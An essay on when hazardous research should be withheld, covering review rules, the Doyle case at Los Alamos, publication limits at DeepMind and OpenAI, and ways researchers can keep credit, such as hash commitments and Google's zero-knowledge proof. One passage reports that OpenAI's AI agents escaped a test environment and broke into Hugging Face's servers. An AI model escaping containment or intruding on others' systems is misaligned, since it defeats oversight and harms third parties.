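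In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits, recommended that the AI field consider the possible harms of its research earlier. Authors would discuss harms in their papers, research managers would look for them before a project was finished, and conferences would consider them in peer review. The recommendations were voluntary and did not cover what to do when a paper seemed too dangerous to publish.

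Commercial competition soon restricted publication more than such recommendations had. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI began tightening control over what their staff could publish around 2022, as they started selling products. Communications teams can now obstruct careful research because it might alarm the public or help a competitor. A safety researcher at such a company may therefore face nondisclosure in practice, even if the company never adopted it as a safety policy.

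Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has a default closer to MIRI's. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that every new project starts at the most private level, and that anyone who wants to make it more open has to justify the change. Apollo decides how widely to share each piece of work by weighing the risks and benefits, an approach it calls *differential publishing*. It also removes sensitive details from what it publishes, and runs an experiment only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms.

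Apollo depends on outside clients, which MIRI did not. It generally asks the organisations it works for, including AI companies whose models it evaluates, to pay a fair market price. To protect its independence, it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome and any work that would misrepresent its findings. But clients may have trade secrets to protect, and Apollo has not stated in its norms who decides what to leave out or when it will reconsider those decisions. If it gave a reason for each redaction, readers could at least tell whether it was withholding a hazardous detail or a client's secret.

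## Who decides, and how to stop restriction from hiding other things

A sound restriction depends on the good judgement of whoever imposes it. The author, their employer, the journal, an independent board or the government could decide whether a result is too hazardous to publish, but each lacks some of the necessary knowledge, and most stand to gain from a particular decision.

| Decider | What it knows best | What it may gain | Whom it answers to |
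|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The result and its limits | Credit and job offers from publishing | The employer and other scientists |
| Employer | The project and related unpublished work | A commercial lead, a good reputation, contented funders | Owners, funders or a government client |
| Journal | The field and what is already public | A notable paper | Its readers and publisher |
| Independent board | What the others show it | Little directly, though members may favour their own field | Whoever appoints it |
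| Government | Intelligence about attackers | Protection of its secrets and policies, and less blame if something goes wrong | Courts and legislators, often slowly |

The employer can stop a paper most easily because it controls the author's job. It also has the most reasons unrelated to public safety for doing so, which makes it a poor choice to make the final decision. A journal can refuse to publish a paper but cannot stop it from appearing elsewhere. A review board is independent only if it can choose its own evidence. The US biosecurity board could not fully do so in 2012, when NIH, which had funded the H5N1 research, also managed the board's meeting. Governments know things about attackers that nobody else does, but they can rarely explain a decision based on secret intelligence.

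### Burden of proof, votes and silence

Reviewers often can't tell whether a paper is hazardous. They will then withhold it if the author has to show that it is safe, and release it if they have to show that it is hazardous. An organisation can set the standard of proof by comparing the harm of releasing a hazardous paper with the harm of withholding a harmless one. If the first is nine times as great, reviewers should withhold any paper with more than a 10% chance of being hazardous. An author can meet that strict standard, but nobody could meet one that required proof that a paper will never help anyone do harm.

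A board's voting rule has a similar effect. Suppose a laboratory produces 200 papers a year, four of them hazardous. Three reviewers read each paper, and each independently recognises 80% of the hazardous papers and mistakenly objects to 10% of the harmless ones.

| Objections needed to block a paper | Hazardous papers released per year | Harmless papers blocked per year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 53 |
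| Two | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Three | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Letting a single reviewer block a paper, instead of requiring two, prevents about one more hazardous release every two and a half years, but it also blocks about 48 more harmless papers every year. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if one hazardous release is worse than blocking about 124 harmless papers. That could be true of a method for making a pathogen more transmissible, but it seems unlikely for most papers. Letting any single member release a paper would be worse still, because the member who most underestimates the danger could release it alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

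Reviewers may also fail to answer in time. If they miss the deadline for 10% of the 200 papers, 20 papers a year get no reply. If silence counts as refusal, nearly 20 harmless papers stay unpublished. If it counts as permission, a hazardous paper is published unreviewed about once every two and a half years. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), a US advocacy group, marked down government agencies that set no reasonable time limits for clearing scientists' unofficial work and did not let scientists go ahead with a disclaimer once a limit had passed.

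For hazardous fields, it would be safer to send unanswered papers to a second reviewer with a separate deadline. If that reviewer also answered 90% of the time, two papers a year would go unanswered, and treating silence as permission would release a hazardous paper about once in 25 years. The risk would be higher if reviewers tended to put off the most difficult papers.

### James Doyle's article on nuclear weapons

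James Doyle, a political scientist, worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory for about 17 years. In his spare time he wrote an article arguing that nuclear deterrence was a myth and that eliminating nuclear weapons was in America's interest. The Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation, reported in 2014 that laboratory rules had not required him to submit work written at home. He submitted the article anyway, and the classification office cleared it on 29 January 2013. The journal *Survival* put it online three days later.

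On 6 February a security team told Doyle that the article contained classified information. The next day three trained classifiers told the laboratory's chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, that they had found nothing secret in it. Doyle, who was also a classifier, agreed with them, but Gerth overruled them all. The Department of Energy's classification office and the State Department later upheld Gerth's decision. Officials have never said what the secret was. The Center concluded in *Secrets got loose at nuclear weapons laboratory, an auditor says* that the secret was most likely a passing mention of Israel's nuclear arsenal, which experts discuss freely but US officials do not confirm.

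The laboratory put Doyle on unpaid leave for a day, suspended his main security clearance for a month and withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. It dismissed him on 8 July 2014, a day after the Center asked the government about the dispute.

Doyle believed that officials had used classification to censor and punish him. He said a manager had told him after an earlier article that the laboratory would review future ones for "message and political content". He said another manager had asked him to balance the new article with arguments in favour of nuclear weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he argued that the misclassification was deliberate and broke Executive Order 13526, which forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

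Laboratory officials said they had dismissed Doyle only because of the budget. His former supervisor said funding for his speciality had been hard to find. Scott Gibbs, a senior manager who has since retired, said that a scientist in the weapons programme had complained that the article might contain classified information, and that a congressional committee staff member had raised the same concern. Gibbs did not think the staff member had objected to Doyle's opinions. Frank Klotz, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (2014), wrote that the department would not tolerate retaliation for scholarly opinions, and asked the department's inspector general to examine the dismissal.

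There is good evidence of confusion over the article's classification. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015) found that the chief classification officer had failed to distribute a new bulletin promptly or issue guidance on how to interpret it. As a result, two analysts in turn cleared an article that the officer then declared classified. The inspectors did not name its author, but the Center's sources said the inquiry covered Doyle's article. David Clark, an internal reviewer at the laboratory, had already called the subject area "subjective and ambiguous". Clark found that another article had also been cleared and then declared classified, which makes it less likely that Gerth invented a secret to punish Doyle. But the inspectors did not consider whether officials were classifying too much.

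The reason for the dismissal is harder to establish. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015) pointed out that the laboratory had laid off only 14 of its more than 10,000 employees in 2014. Doyle had worked with this campaign group, but the figure still makes his selection look suspicious, unless few projects needed a policy analyst. An independent investigation could have compared Doyle with the colleagues the laboratory kept. The group said the inspector general had not carried out the promised investigation more than a year after the dismissal.

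Doyle's two whistleblower complaints did not resolve the matter either. The first, about the earlier penalties, failed on appeal two weeks before he lost his job. DOE's whistleblower rules protected employees who revealed a substantial violation of a law or rule, and its Office of Hearings and Appeals held that a "debatable assertion" that an official had misapplied guidance did not qualify (*In the matter of James E. Doyle*, 2014). Jacobson (2015), in *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst*, reported that the department had accepted the second complaint, about the loss of his job, and sent it to mediation. In August 2015, the company that ran the laboratory asked for the complaint to be thrown out. It is unclear how the case ended.

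### DeepMind's rules on "strategic" papers

For its April 2025 report on Google DeepMind, the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers faced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

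The embargo is consistent with an ordinary commercial motive. Former researchers made a more serious claim, that DeepMind had also held back results that made Google's models look bad. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the papers. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing, but this was too general to show what had happened to any particular paper.

A related dispute became public in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration in DeepMind's London office over legal limits on what staff can say. Most of these staff had signed an agreement not to criticise the company, according to *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. One employee argued that the public had a right to know about the technology's possible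 harms, and dozens had joined a group to discuss the agreement.

According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the company maintains that it does not hold people who have left to this agreement, and that it has revised the terms it offers to recruits. Researchers want it to change the older agreements too. Despite Google's assurance, a cautious employee may still stay silent as long as the clause remains in the contract. The clause also makes the claims about withheld papers harder to check, because the people who could confirm or deny them may be afraid to speak.

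### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes what followed.

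On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that the company had explained nothing more. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged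 open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

Neither side's account is enough to decide who was right. Someone can be authorised to talk to an evaluator and still send it something they should have withheld. But OpenAI itself investigated the alleged breach and has not publicly said which information or rule was involved. Other employees who deal with METR therefore have little idea what would get them fired, so even a justified dismissal could make them share less than they should.

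### Safeguards, and what they would have changed

The US Department of Energy's written rules to stop officials from suppressing research have recently become weaker. The department's *DOE Scientific Integrity Policy* (2024) prohibited undue delay and required more public reporting. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to restore their January 2021 policies, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Trump Signed Executive Order* (2025). The department adopted a shorter policy that July and added an order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), in August 2026.

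| Safeguard | Policy of January 2024 | Rules in force since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reasons for secrecy | No classification to suppress results, unless they meet the criteria for secrecy | No classification to suppress results |
| Deadlines | No undue delay, but no set number of days | None |
| Appeal | Senior career official as ombudsperson, and procedures for resolving allegations | Official who gives advice or facilitation, and a dispute process with no specified steps |
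| Published counts | Yearly public total of investigations and appeals | None |
| Protected reporting | Whistleblower laws and confidential reporting | Whistleblower laws |

The department may not have lost much in practice, since the American Institute of Physics thought the 2024 policy had not significantly changed the processes researchers had to follow. The new order also leaves the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, free to set separate policies.

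#### Hazard-only criteria and written reasons

The Department of Energy's *DOE Scientific Integrity Policy* (2025) lets laboratory staff express personal opinions on scientific policy if they do not present them as the government's. *Survival* printed a disclaimer with Doyle's article saying that the views in it were not the government's. The policy also commits the department not to use classification to suppress scientific results. Neither provision would have helped Doyle much, because the officials said they were protecting a secret, and all classified information must stay protected.

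A test based on actual harm would have been more useful. If the secret was Israel's arsenal, Gerth would have had to explain how an enemy could benefit from another mention of it. At DeepMind, the test would have ruled out both the commercial embargo and the alleged suppression of unflattering results. Few companies would accept such a test for all their papers. More realistically, they could review hazards and trade secrets separately, so that nobody could present one as the other. OpenAI would then have had to say whether the information shared with METR could help anyone do harm or was merely confidential.

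A hazard test works only if the people applying it write down their reasons, which the department's current rules do not require. One analyst at Los Alamos told the inspectors that the chief classification officer had not explained to his staff why he classified one article but not others on the same subject. Written reasons would have exposed any inconsistency, and cleared reviewers could have read them even if they were secret. If each withheld DeepMind paper had come with a short note explaining why, an outside auditor could have compared the note with the paper. At OpenAI, the researchers could have responded to a statement of which message broke which rule.

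#### Deadlines and appeals

Deadlines would have helped most at DeepMind, where a paper could get stuck with any of several approvers. OpenAI's staff could have used a named person who had to answer quickly when they asked what METR was allowed to see, and whose reply would have been evidence that they had permission. Doyle got clearance quickly, but officials reversed it within about a week. He needed a guarantee that nobody would punish him for relying on it. Even with that guarantee, the laboratory could have tried to limit the article's circulation, although *Survival*'s editor said it never did.

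Doyle also had several chances to appeal, but each official looked at only part of the dispute. The two classification offices decided whether the article contained a secret, and the hearings office decided whether his complaint qualified for whistleblower protection. Clark, who worked for the laboratory, found no evidence that managers had infringed Doyle's intellectual freedom, but he did not explain how he reached that conclusion. Someone outside the laboratory needed the power to examine both the classification and the managers' motives, and to postpone the dismissal until that review was finished.

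The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2026) describes a fuller process for complaints that the department accepts. An investigator examines the complaint, an administrative judge holds a hearing, and the office's director can review the decision. All three are independent of the contractor that runs the laboratory, though they still work for the department. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Doyle's first complaint did not get far enough for this process to help.

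OpenAI could have let an outside investigator read the messages sent to METR before it dismissed anyone. The investigator could have determined whether the alleged breach happened without making the information public. DeepMind's authors could have appealed to scientists with no stake in Google's products, who would have found it easier to approve a paper that embarrassed the company.

#### Published counts and protected channels

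The 2024 policy required the department to publish the number of investigations and appeals, which would have missed authors who accepted a refusal without complaining. A more useful report would count refused and delayed papers and give the reason for each decision. If DeepMind had published such a report, an employee who knew that the company had blocked an unflattering paper could have checked whether it gave the right reason. Los Alamos could have reported how often it classified an article after clearing it, and what happened to the author. This would have helped test Doyle's claim that others had published similar information without punishment. Counts would have revealed little about three dismissals at OpenAI.

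A protected channel would have made the greatest difference at OpenAI. Before METR began its work, OpenAI could have agreed in writing what staff could tell METR and promised not to punish anyone who kept to those terms. In return, METR could have accepted a duty of confidentiality, so its investigators could see hazardous details without releasing them. DeepMind could similarly exempt what staff tell regulators and approved evaluators from its non-criticism clauses. Staff could then report a suppressed safety result without giving a commercial secret to a competitor.

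Doyle had a protected channel, but only for reporting serious wrongdoing. Authors who honestly dispute whether a result should be secret deserve the same protection, because an author who isn't allowed to read the classification guides can rarely prove that an official broke them.

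## What restriction costs researchers, and how they can still get credit

Even a fair review, with deadlines and an appeal, can leave an author unable to publish anything for a year or more. Some researchers would hardly mind, while others would leave or refuse to join, depending largely on why they wanted to publish.

### What employers pay for silence

Employers can offer researchers more money in return for not publishing, and economists have tried to measure how much more. Average salaries are a poor guide, because firms that let scientists publish may also attract more able ones, who would earn more anywhere. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the offers received by postdoctoral biologists who each had several. Firms that let their scientists choose and publish their own research offered the same person less money. The difference in salary doesn't measure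 the value of publishing alone, because those jobs also came with more freedom to choose projects.

Later surveys showed that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay. Candidates wanted more money to give it up if they cared about recognition from other scientists or contributing to society, came from top universities, or thought themselves especially able.

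In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in several industrial jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden, so a secretive employer could hire people like them cheaply. But abler scientists tended to demand more, so the employer would probably end up with a weaker team. Scientists' motives for publishing also affect how long they stay. Someone who publishes mainly to get a better job later may accept a secret post, then leave or ask for a large raise once the gap in their publication record starts to hurt their prospects.

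These surveys asked about hypothetical jobs, and many respondents had not yet had to find a second job with few publications. There appears to be no comparable study of AI researchers. The complaints about publication rules at Google DeepMind come from people unhappy enough to talk to journalists, so we can't tell from them how many of their colleagues would accept secrecy for the right salary.

### Secret patents and the research that did not follow

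Restriction also holds back people who would have built on a result. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 patent applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. That was about one application in 25, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Gross (2022) used these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to study what happens when inventions are kept secret for several years.

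Applicants who received a secrecy order could not get a patent until officials lifted the order, could not appeal, and risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed applications could have an invention made secret, but the Patent Office would release it only if all four agreed. Officials tended to be cautious and leave the orders in place.

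Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the programme's sudden end on 30 November 1945, when the Patent Office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. By then, an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each year's secret patents with open ones of the same age and technical class, then looked at how the difference changed from year to year.

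Among applicants without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The 1940 patents stayed secret longer, and most of the citations they missed were from inventions that came three or four years later. The gap then faded. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years, but not permanently.

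The effect on the firms themselves lasted longer. Those with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields and were still less active there in 1960. Small firms without a government customer suffered most. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, although Gross thinks small firms more likely cut back on research.

Firms with government research contracts showed no detectable loss of citations. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so the people most able to use it may have learned of it anyway. Contractors differed from other firms in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is the best statistical evidence that giving selected researchers access can preserve much of the follow-on work.

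The secrecy also seems to have worked, since new technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. Congress kept the system after the war but softened it in 1951 by adding a right of appeal and making each order lapse after a year unless an agency renews it.

Pathogen controls offer weaker evidence. After the anthrax letters of 2001, two US laws tightened the rules on who could work with dangerous pathogens and how. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. According to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, laboratories published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* reports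 a two- to fivefold rise in the funding spent per paper.

The number of papers and the number of researchers publishing them both grew, so the laws did not drive people out of the field. Funding grew much faster, and a sudden increase in funding can lower the number of papers per dollar even without new rules, because laboratories take years to build and staff. The laws also controlled materials and people rather than manuscripts. The study is therefore a reason to budget for security, but it provides little evidence about what happens when an author can't publish.

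### Who loses most from a delay

None of these studies followed individual careers after a delay, but simple arithmetic shows that a delay affects early-career researchers most. Suppose two researchers each finish a paper every six months, and one applies for a new job after two years and the other after ten. If the paper each has just finished is delayed, the first is missing one of four papers and the second one of twenty.

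| Embargo on each paper | Public papers after 2 years | Public papers after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 |
| 6 months | 3 | 19 |
| 12 months | 2 | 18 |
| 24 months | 0 | 16 |

A one-year embargo might hide half of a junior researcher's papers but only a tenth of a senior researcher's. The hidden papers are the most recent ones, which are probably the best guide to what a young researcher can do. Senior staff who set the rules may underestimate the damage because the same embargo barely changes their own publication lists. Permanent secrecy is worse for both researchers, since the papers never come out and the gap in their publication records keeps growing.

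### The inventors at GCHQ

The best-known case of lost credit involves *public-key cryptography*, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret.

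Researchers in the United States soon reached the same ideas independently. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced essentially the same method Cocks had found. It became known as RSA, after their initials.

GCHQ waited until December 1997 to reveal its staff's work, a month after Ellis died. He had written a history of the work in 1987, but the agency released it only after his death. The two groups that had published their work had long since received the credit, and they won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2002 and 2015. Cocks became a fellow of the Royal Society in 2015, more than 40 years after his discovery.

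Independent rediscovery took two to six years, depending on the result. Until then, GCHQ could argue that secrecy kept a useful method from other countries. After 1977, anyone could read about both practical methods, and secrecy mainly hid that GCHQ had found them first. That may have had some value, because an intelligence agency doesn't want others to know how advanced its research is, but it was a much weaker reason for secrecy, which lasted another 20 years.

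Dated internal papers eventually established the order of events, so the inventors lost recognition because of the delay, not a lack of proof. If GCHQ had released the papers in 1978, Cocks would still have published second, but he would have been young enough that recognition could have affected the rest of his career.

### Reputation among people with clearances

Cocks and Williamson had colleagues who knew what they had done. Secret organisations can develop this kind of recognition much further, and the US nuclear weapons laboratories are the best-studied example. The historian Peter Westwick describes how a classified scientific community formed in the national laboratories early in the Cold War, with its own reports, journals and conferences. Scientists with clearances could read and criticise each other's work and earn a reputation for their own.

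The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied weapons scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that written papers counted for less there than at a university. Designers earned respect through the devices they had worked on and by defending their ideas in front of colleagues. They shared much of their knowledge by word of mouth, so someone could be famous inside the laboratory but almost unknown outside it, and it was often hard to tell who had authored what.

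Peer review of restricted research can still be demanding. Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design weapons and checked each other's work, so the reviewers had good reason to look for mistakes. Reviewers have less reason to do so when a team's only cleared colleagues are a few friends. The number of cleared experts limits how good the review can be, so clearing fewer people to prevent leaks makes it worse.

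An internal publication can become public later. The National Security Agency has run classified technical journals since the 1950s and has declassified many of their articles. But it removed some authors' names before release, so readers of those articles don't know whom to credit. If the editors of a secret journal want its authors to be able to claim credit later, they need to decide early whether names will be released with the articles.

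Researchers can get credit more easily through prizes and degrees, which can be public even when the research is not. The US Department of Energy's Ernest Orlando Lawrence Award includes a category for national security, and the department can praise secret work in general terms in the award citations. The Naval Postgraduate School in California accepts classified theses. An employer who can't read such a thesis still knows that examiners passed it. But a degree certifies a minimum standard, so it does little to distinguish a brilliant researcher from a competent one.

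### Sealed envelopes, pseudonyms and referees

For centuries the French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes from people who want to establish priority without publishing. The Academy records the date and keeps the envelope unopened until the depositor or their heirs ask for it. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to delay its fission papers in the spring of 1939, but that October, after war had broken out, it deposited a sealed note on chain reactions. The Academy opened the note after the war.

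Another envelope stayed sealed for 60 years. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a manuscript on random processes. He killed himself that June as German troops approached. When the Academy opened the envelope in 2000, mathematicians found that the manuscript anticipated important parts of a theory Kiyosi Itô had developed independently in the 1940s. The deposit proved what Doeblin had known and when, but nobody had reviewed the manuscript and hardly anyone had known it existed.

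Publishing under a pseudonym does the opposite, releasing the work but hiding the author. William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery, published a famous test for small samples in 1908 as "Student", because the company did not let staff publish under their own names. Leading statisticians knew who Student was, so Gosset still had a reputation among the people who mattered most to his work. An author in his position who applied to strangers for a job would have needed Guinness's permission to claim the paper. A pseudonym helps mainly when the danger is to the author, for instance because a criminal or a foreign agency might pressure anyone known to hold details left out of the paper. It doesn't make a hazardous method safer to publish.

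Redacted papers usually serve authors better. The botulinum and DNA-screening papers appeared in recognised journals under their authors' names, and a hiring committee could read the main findings immediately. How much credit authors get depends on what is left after redaction. If the method was the clever part and the journal removed it, readers may see only an unsurprising conclusion.

When no part of the work can be published, the nearest substitute is a letter from a *cleared referee*, an expert who is allowed to read the restricted work and describe its quality to outsiders. A useful letter would state how many restricted papers the referee had read, what the applicant had contributed to each, and how the papers compared with good published work in the same field. A security reviewer would have to check the letter, and the applicant may not have time for that if a deadline is close.

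The committee can check the referee's standing but not the referee's opinion of the restricted paper. If the employer chooses the referee, or the referee works on the same project, the committee has good reason to discount any praise. It would be better for someone outside the project to choose referees and publish how often each gives the highest grade. The committee would learn almost nothing from a grade of "outstanding" if the referee gave it to nine restricted papers out of ten.

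### How a cryptographic commitment works

Scientists once protected priority with anagrams. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a jumble of letters that concealed a discovery about Saturn. Kepler rearranged them into a different Latin sentence, about moons of Mars. An anagram is weak evidence because the same letters can spell more than one message. A cryptographic commitment avoids this problem with a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code. The procedure is as follows:

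1. The author finishes a document that contains the result, the method and the names of everyone who contributed.
2. A computer generates a long random string, which the author adds to the end of the document.
3. The author runs both through a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is 64 letters and digits long.
4. The author publishes this code somewhere that dates it reliably.
5. When the restriction ends, the author releases the document and the random string. Anyone can run the function again and check that the code matches.

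In symbols, the author publishes *c* = H(*document* ‖ *r*), where H is the hash function, *r* is the random string and ‖ means that *r* is appended to the document.

The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the committed text. If a cryptographer committed, without a random string, to a single sentence naming a weak encryption method, an outsider with an ordinary computer could hash a million likely versions of the sentence in about a second and look for a match. With a random string of 256 binary digits, the outsider would also have to guess the string from 2^256 possibilities, which no computer could do.

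Authors can't cheat by preparing two documents with the same code, because finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take about 2^128 attempts with the best public methods. But a commitment meant to last for decades depends on the hash function staying secure, so after the cryptographic discoveries of 2026, a cautious author might publish codes from two unrelated functions.

The date also needs independent evidence, since an author could alter a personal website. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the New York Times that covered all the documents its customers had registered, and nobody could change every printed copy.

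Once the author reveals the document, a hash commitment proves that this exact document existed by the date the commitment was published. It doesn't prove that the document is correct, because an author can hash a false proof as easily as a true one.

A published hash also doesn't prove who did the work. A colleague who saw the draft could put a different name on it and publish a hash first. Someone could also publish hashes of 50 different guesses and later reveal only the right one. This works for predictions but is much less useful for a mathematical proof or a working method, which nobody is likely to guess correctly.

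Anthropic used hashes on 7 April 2026, when its researchers reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the company could describe few of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes 15 hashes of reports and attack programs. The researchers promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the affected developer about the flaw.

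The post describes hashing each document unchanged and doesn't mention adding a random string. That is reasonable for a long technical report, because an outsider could hardly guess its exact wording. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledged that the hashes proved nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty".

The hashes work well for holding a company to its claims, because readers know how many documents to expect and when, and can complain if one fails to appear. They do less for individual researchers, because the post names 26 contributors but does not link them to specific hashes. The model also found almost all the flaws without human help after a first instruction. Even after Anthropic releases a document, a hiring committee would still have to ask what the applicant did.

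Anthropic and OpenAI could use a commitment for the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 by giving a journal only a hash of the manuscript. The journal could then vouch for the date without holding the hazardous method. Publishing the hash would also work, but it would reveal a date the companies want to keep private.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further than a commitment because it lets readers verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Google used one in March 2026 for a result about how quantum computers might one day break elliptic-curve cryptography.

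Craig Gidney, a researcher on the project, explains how this came about in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). Gidney had found a way to cut the computing resources needed for such attacks by about a factor of ten. Gidney had published similar improvements before, but this time met objections that publication might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the attack's resource requirements, so that defenders could plan, and to withhold the circuit design. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company consulted the US government and wanted others to be able to verify the claim without showing criminals how to carry out the attack.

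According to Symbolic Software (2026), Google proved that it had a circuit of the stated size that correctly performed one essential calculation on 9,024 test inputs. An ordinary computer can simulate this kind of circuit, so the test did not need a quantum computer. A hash function generated the inputs, so Google could not choose ones that its circuit happened to get right. Anyone could check the resulting file without seeing the circuit.

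A test on samples can miss rare errors. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have almost no chance of passing all 9,024 tests. One that failed on 0.1% would have about a one in 8,300 chance (0.999^9,024), so a dishonest author could make trivial changes to it until it passed. Readers could therefore be confident that the circuit worked on nearly all inputs, but not on every one. The proof also covered only one step of the attack. Google's larger conclusion, that an early quantum computer might break a key in as little as nine minutes, depended on further estimates that readers had to judge in the usual way.

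The proof was also only as reliable as the software behind it. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of an apparently much better circuit. The security company had exploited mistakes in Google's code that let the software accept false claims, and had made no quantum discovery. Google corrected the code, and its scientific results were unaffected. But a hiring committee would not have spotted the mistakes, and would have had to rely on specialists who had a reason to look.

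The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that required similar resources to Google's and slightly improved on one of its figures. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported the result the next day. Schrottenloher had worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, one of which explained a closely related technique. Gidney had known that those papers revealed the secret and had not expected it to last the year.

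Gidney now thinks Google should have published its solution, for three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find (the idea hazard). And a hostile government or criminal can learn from the proof exactly whom to threaten for the details. The first two reasons are strongest when outsiders can work on the problem with a computer and published papers.

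The proof worked much better for giving credit than for keeping the circuits secret. Google's researchers had a public paper under their names, with a claim that other specialists could test. When Schrottenloher reproduced the circuits, the proof had already shown that Google's team had them. Gidney publicly congratulated Schrottenloher on being first to match them, so Schrottenloher got credit too.

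Few hazardous results would suit the same treatment, because it requires a precise statement that a computer can check, such as "this circuit gives the right answer". A claim like "this experiment shows why the model deceived its users" can't be put in that form. For the weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI, a proof would probably have had to name the affected method, and the companies were trying to avoid naming it.

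### What a hiring committee could check, and when

A committee that meets next month needs evidence it can use now. Some of these methods provide it, while others only preserve a researcher's claim to credit so it can be made later.

| Device | What the committee can check while the result is secret | What it can check after release |
|---|---|---|
| Internal paper or prize | That cleared colleagues valued the work | The paper itself, if the author's name is still on it |
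| Letter from a cleared referee | The referee's identity and standing | Whether the praise was deserved |
| Redacted paper | The authors, the main finding and any peer review | The missing details |
| Pseudonymous paper | The paper, but not who wrote it | The author's identity, with proof |
| Sealed deposit | That the applicant deposited something on a certain date | What it said |
| Cryptographic commitment | That someone published a code on a certain date | That the document existed by then |
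| Zero-knowledge proof | That the authors have something that passes a stated test | How it works |
| Later award | Nothing | That experts valued the result |

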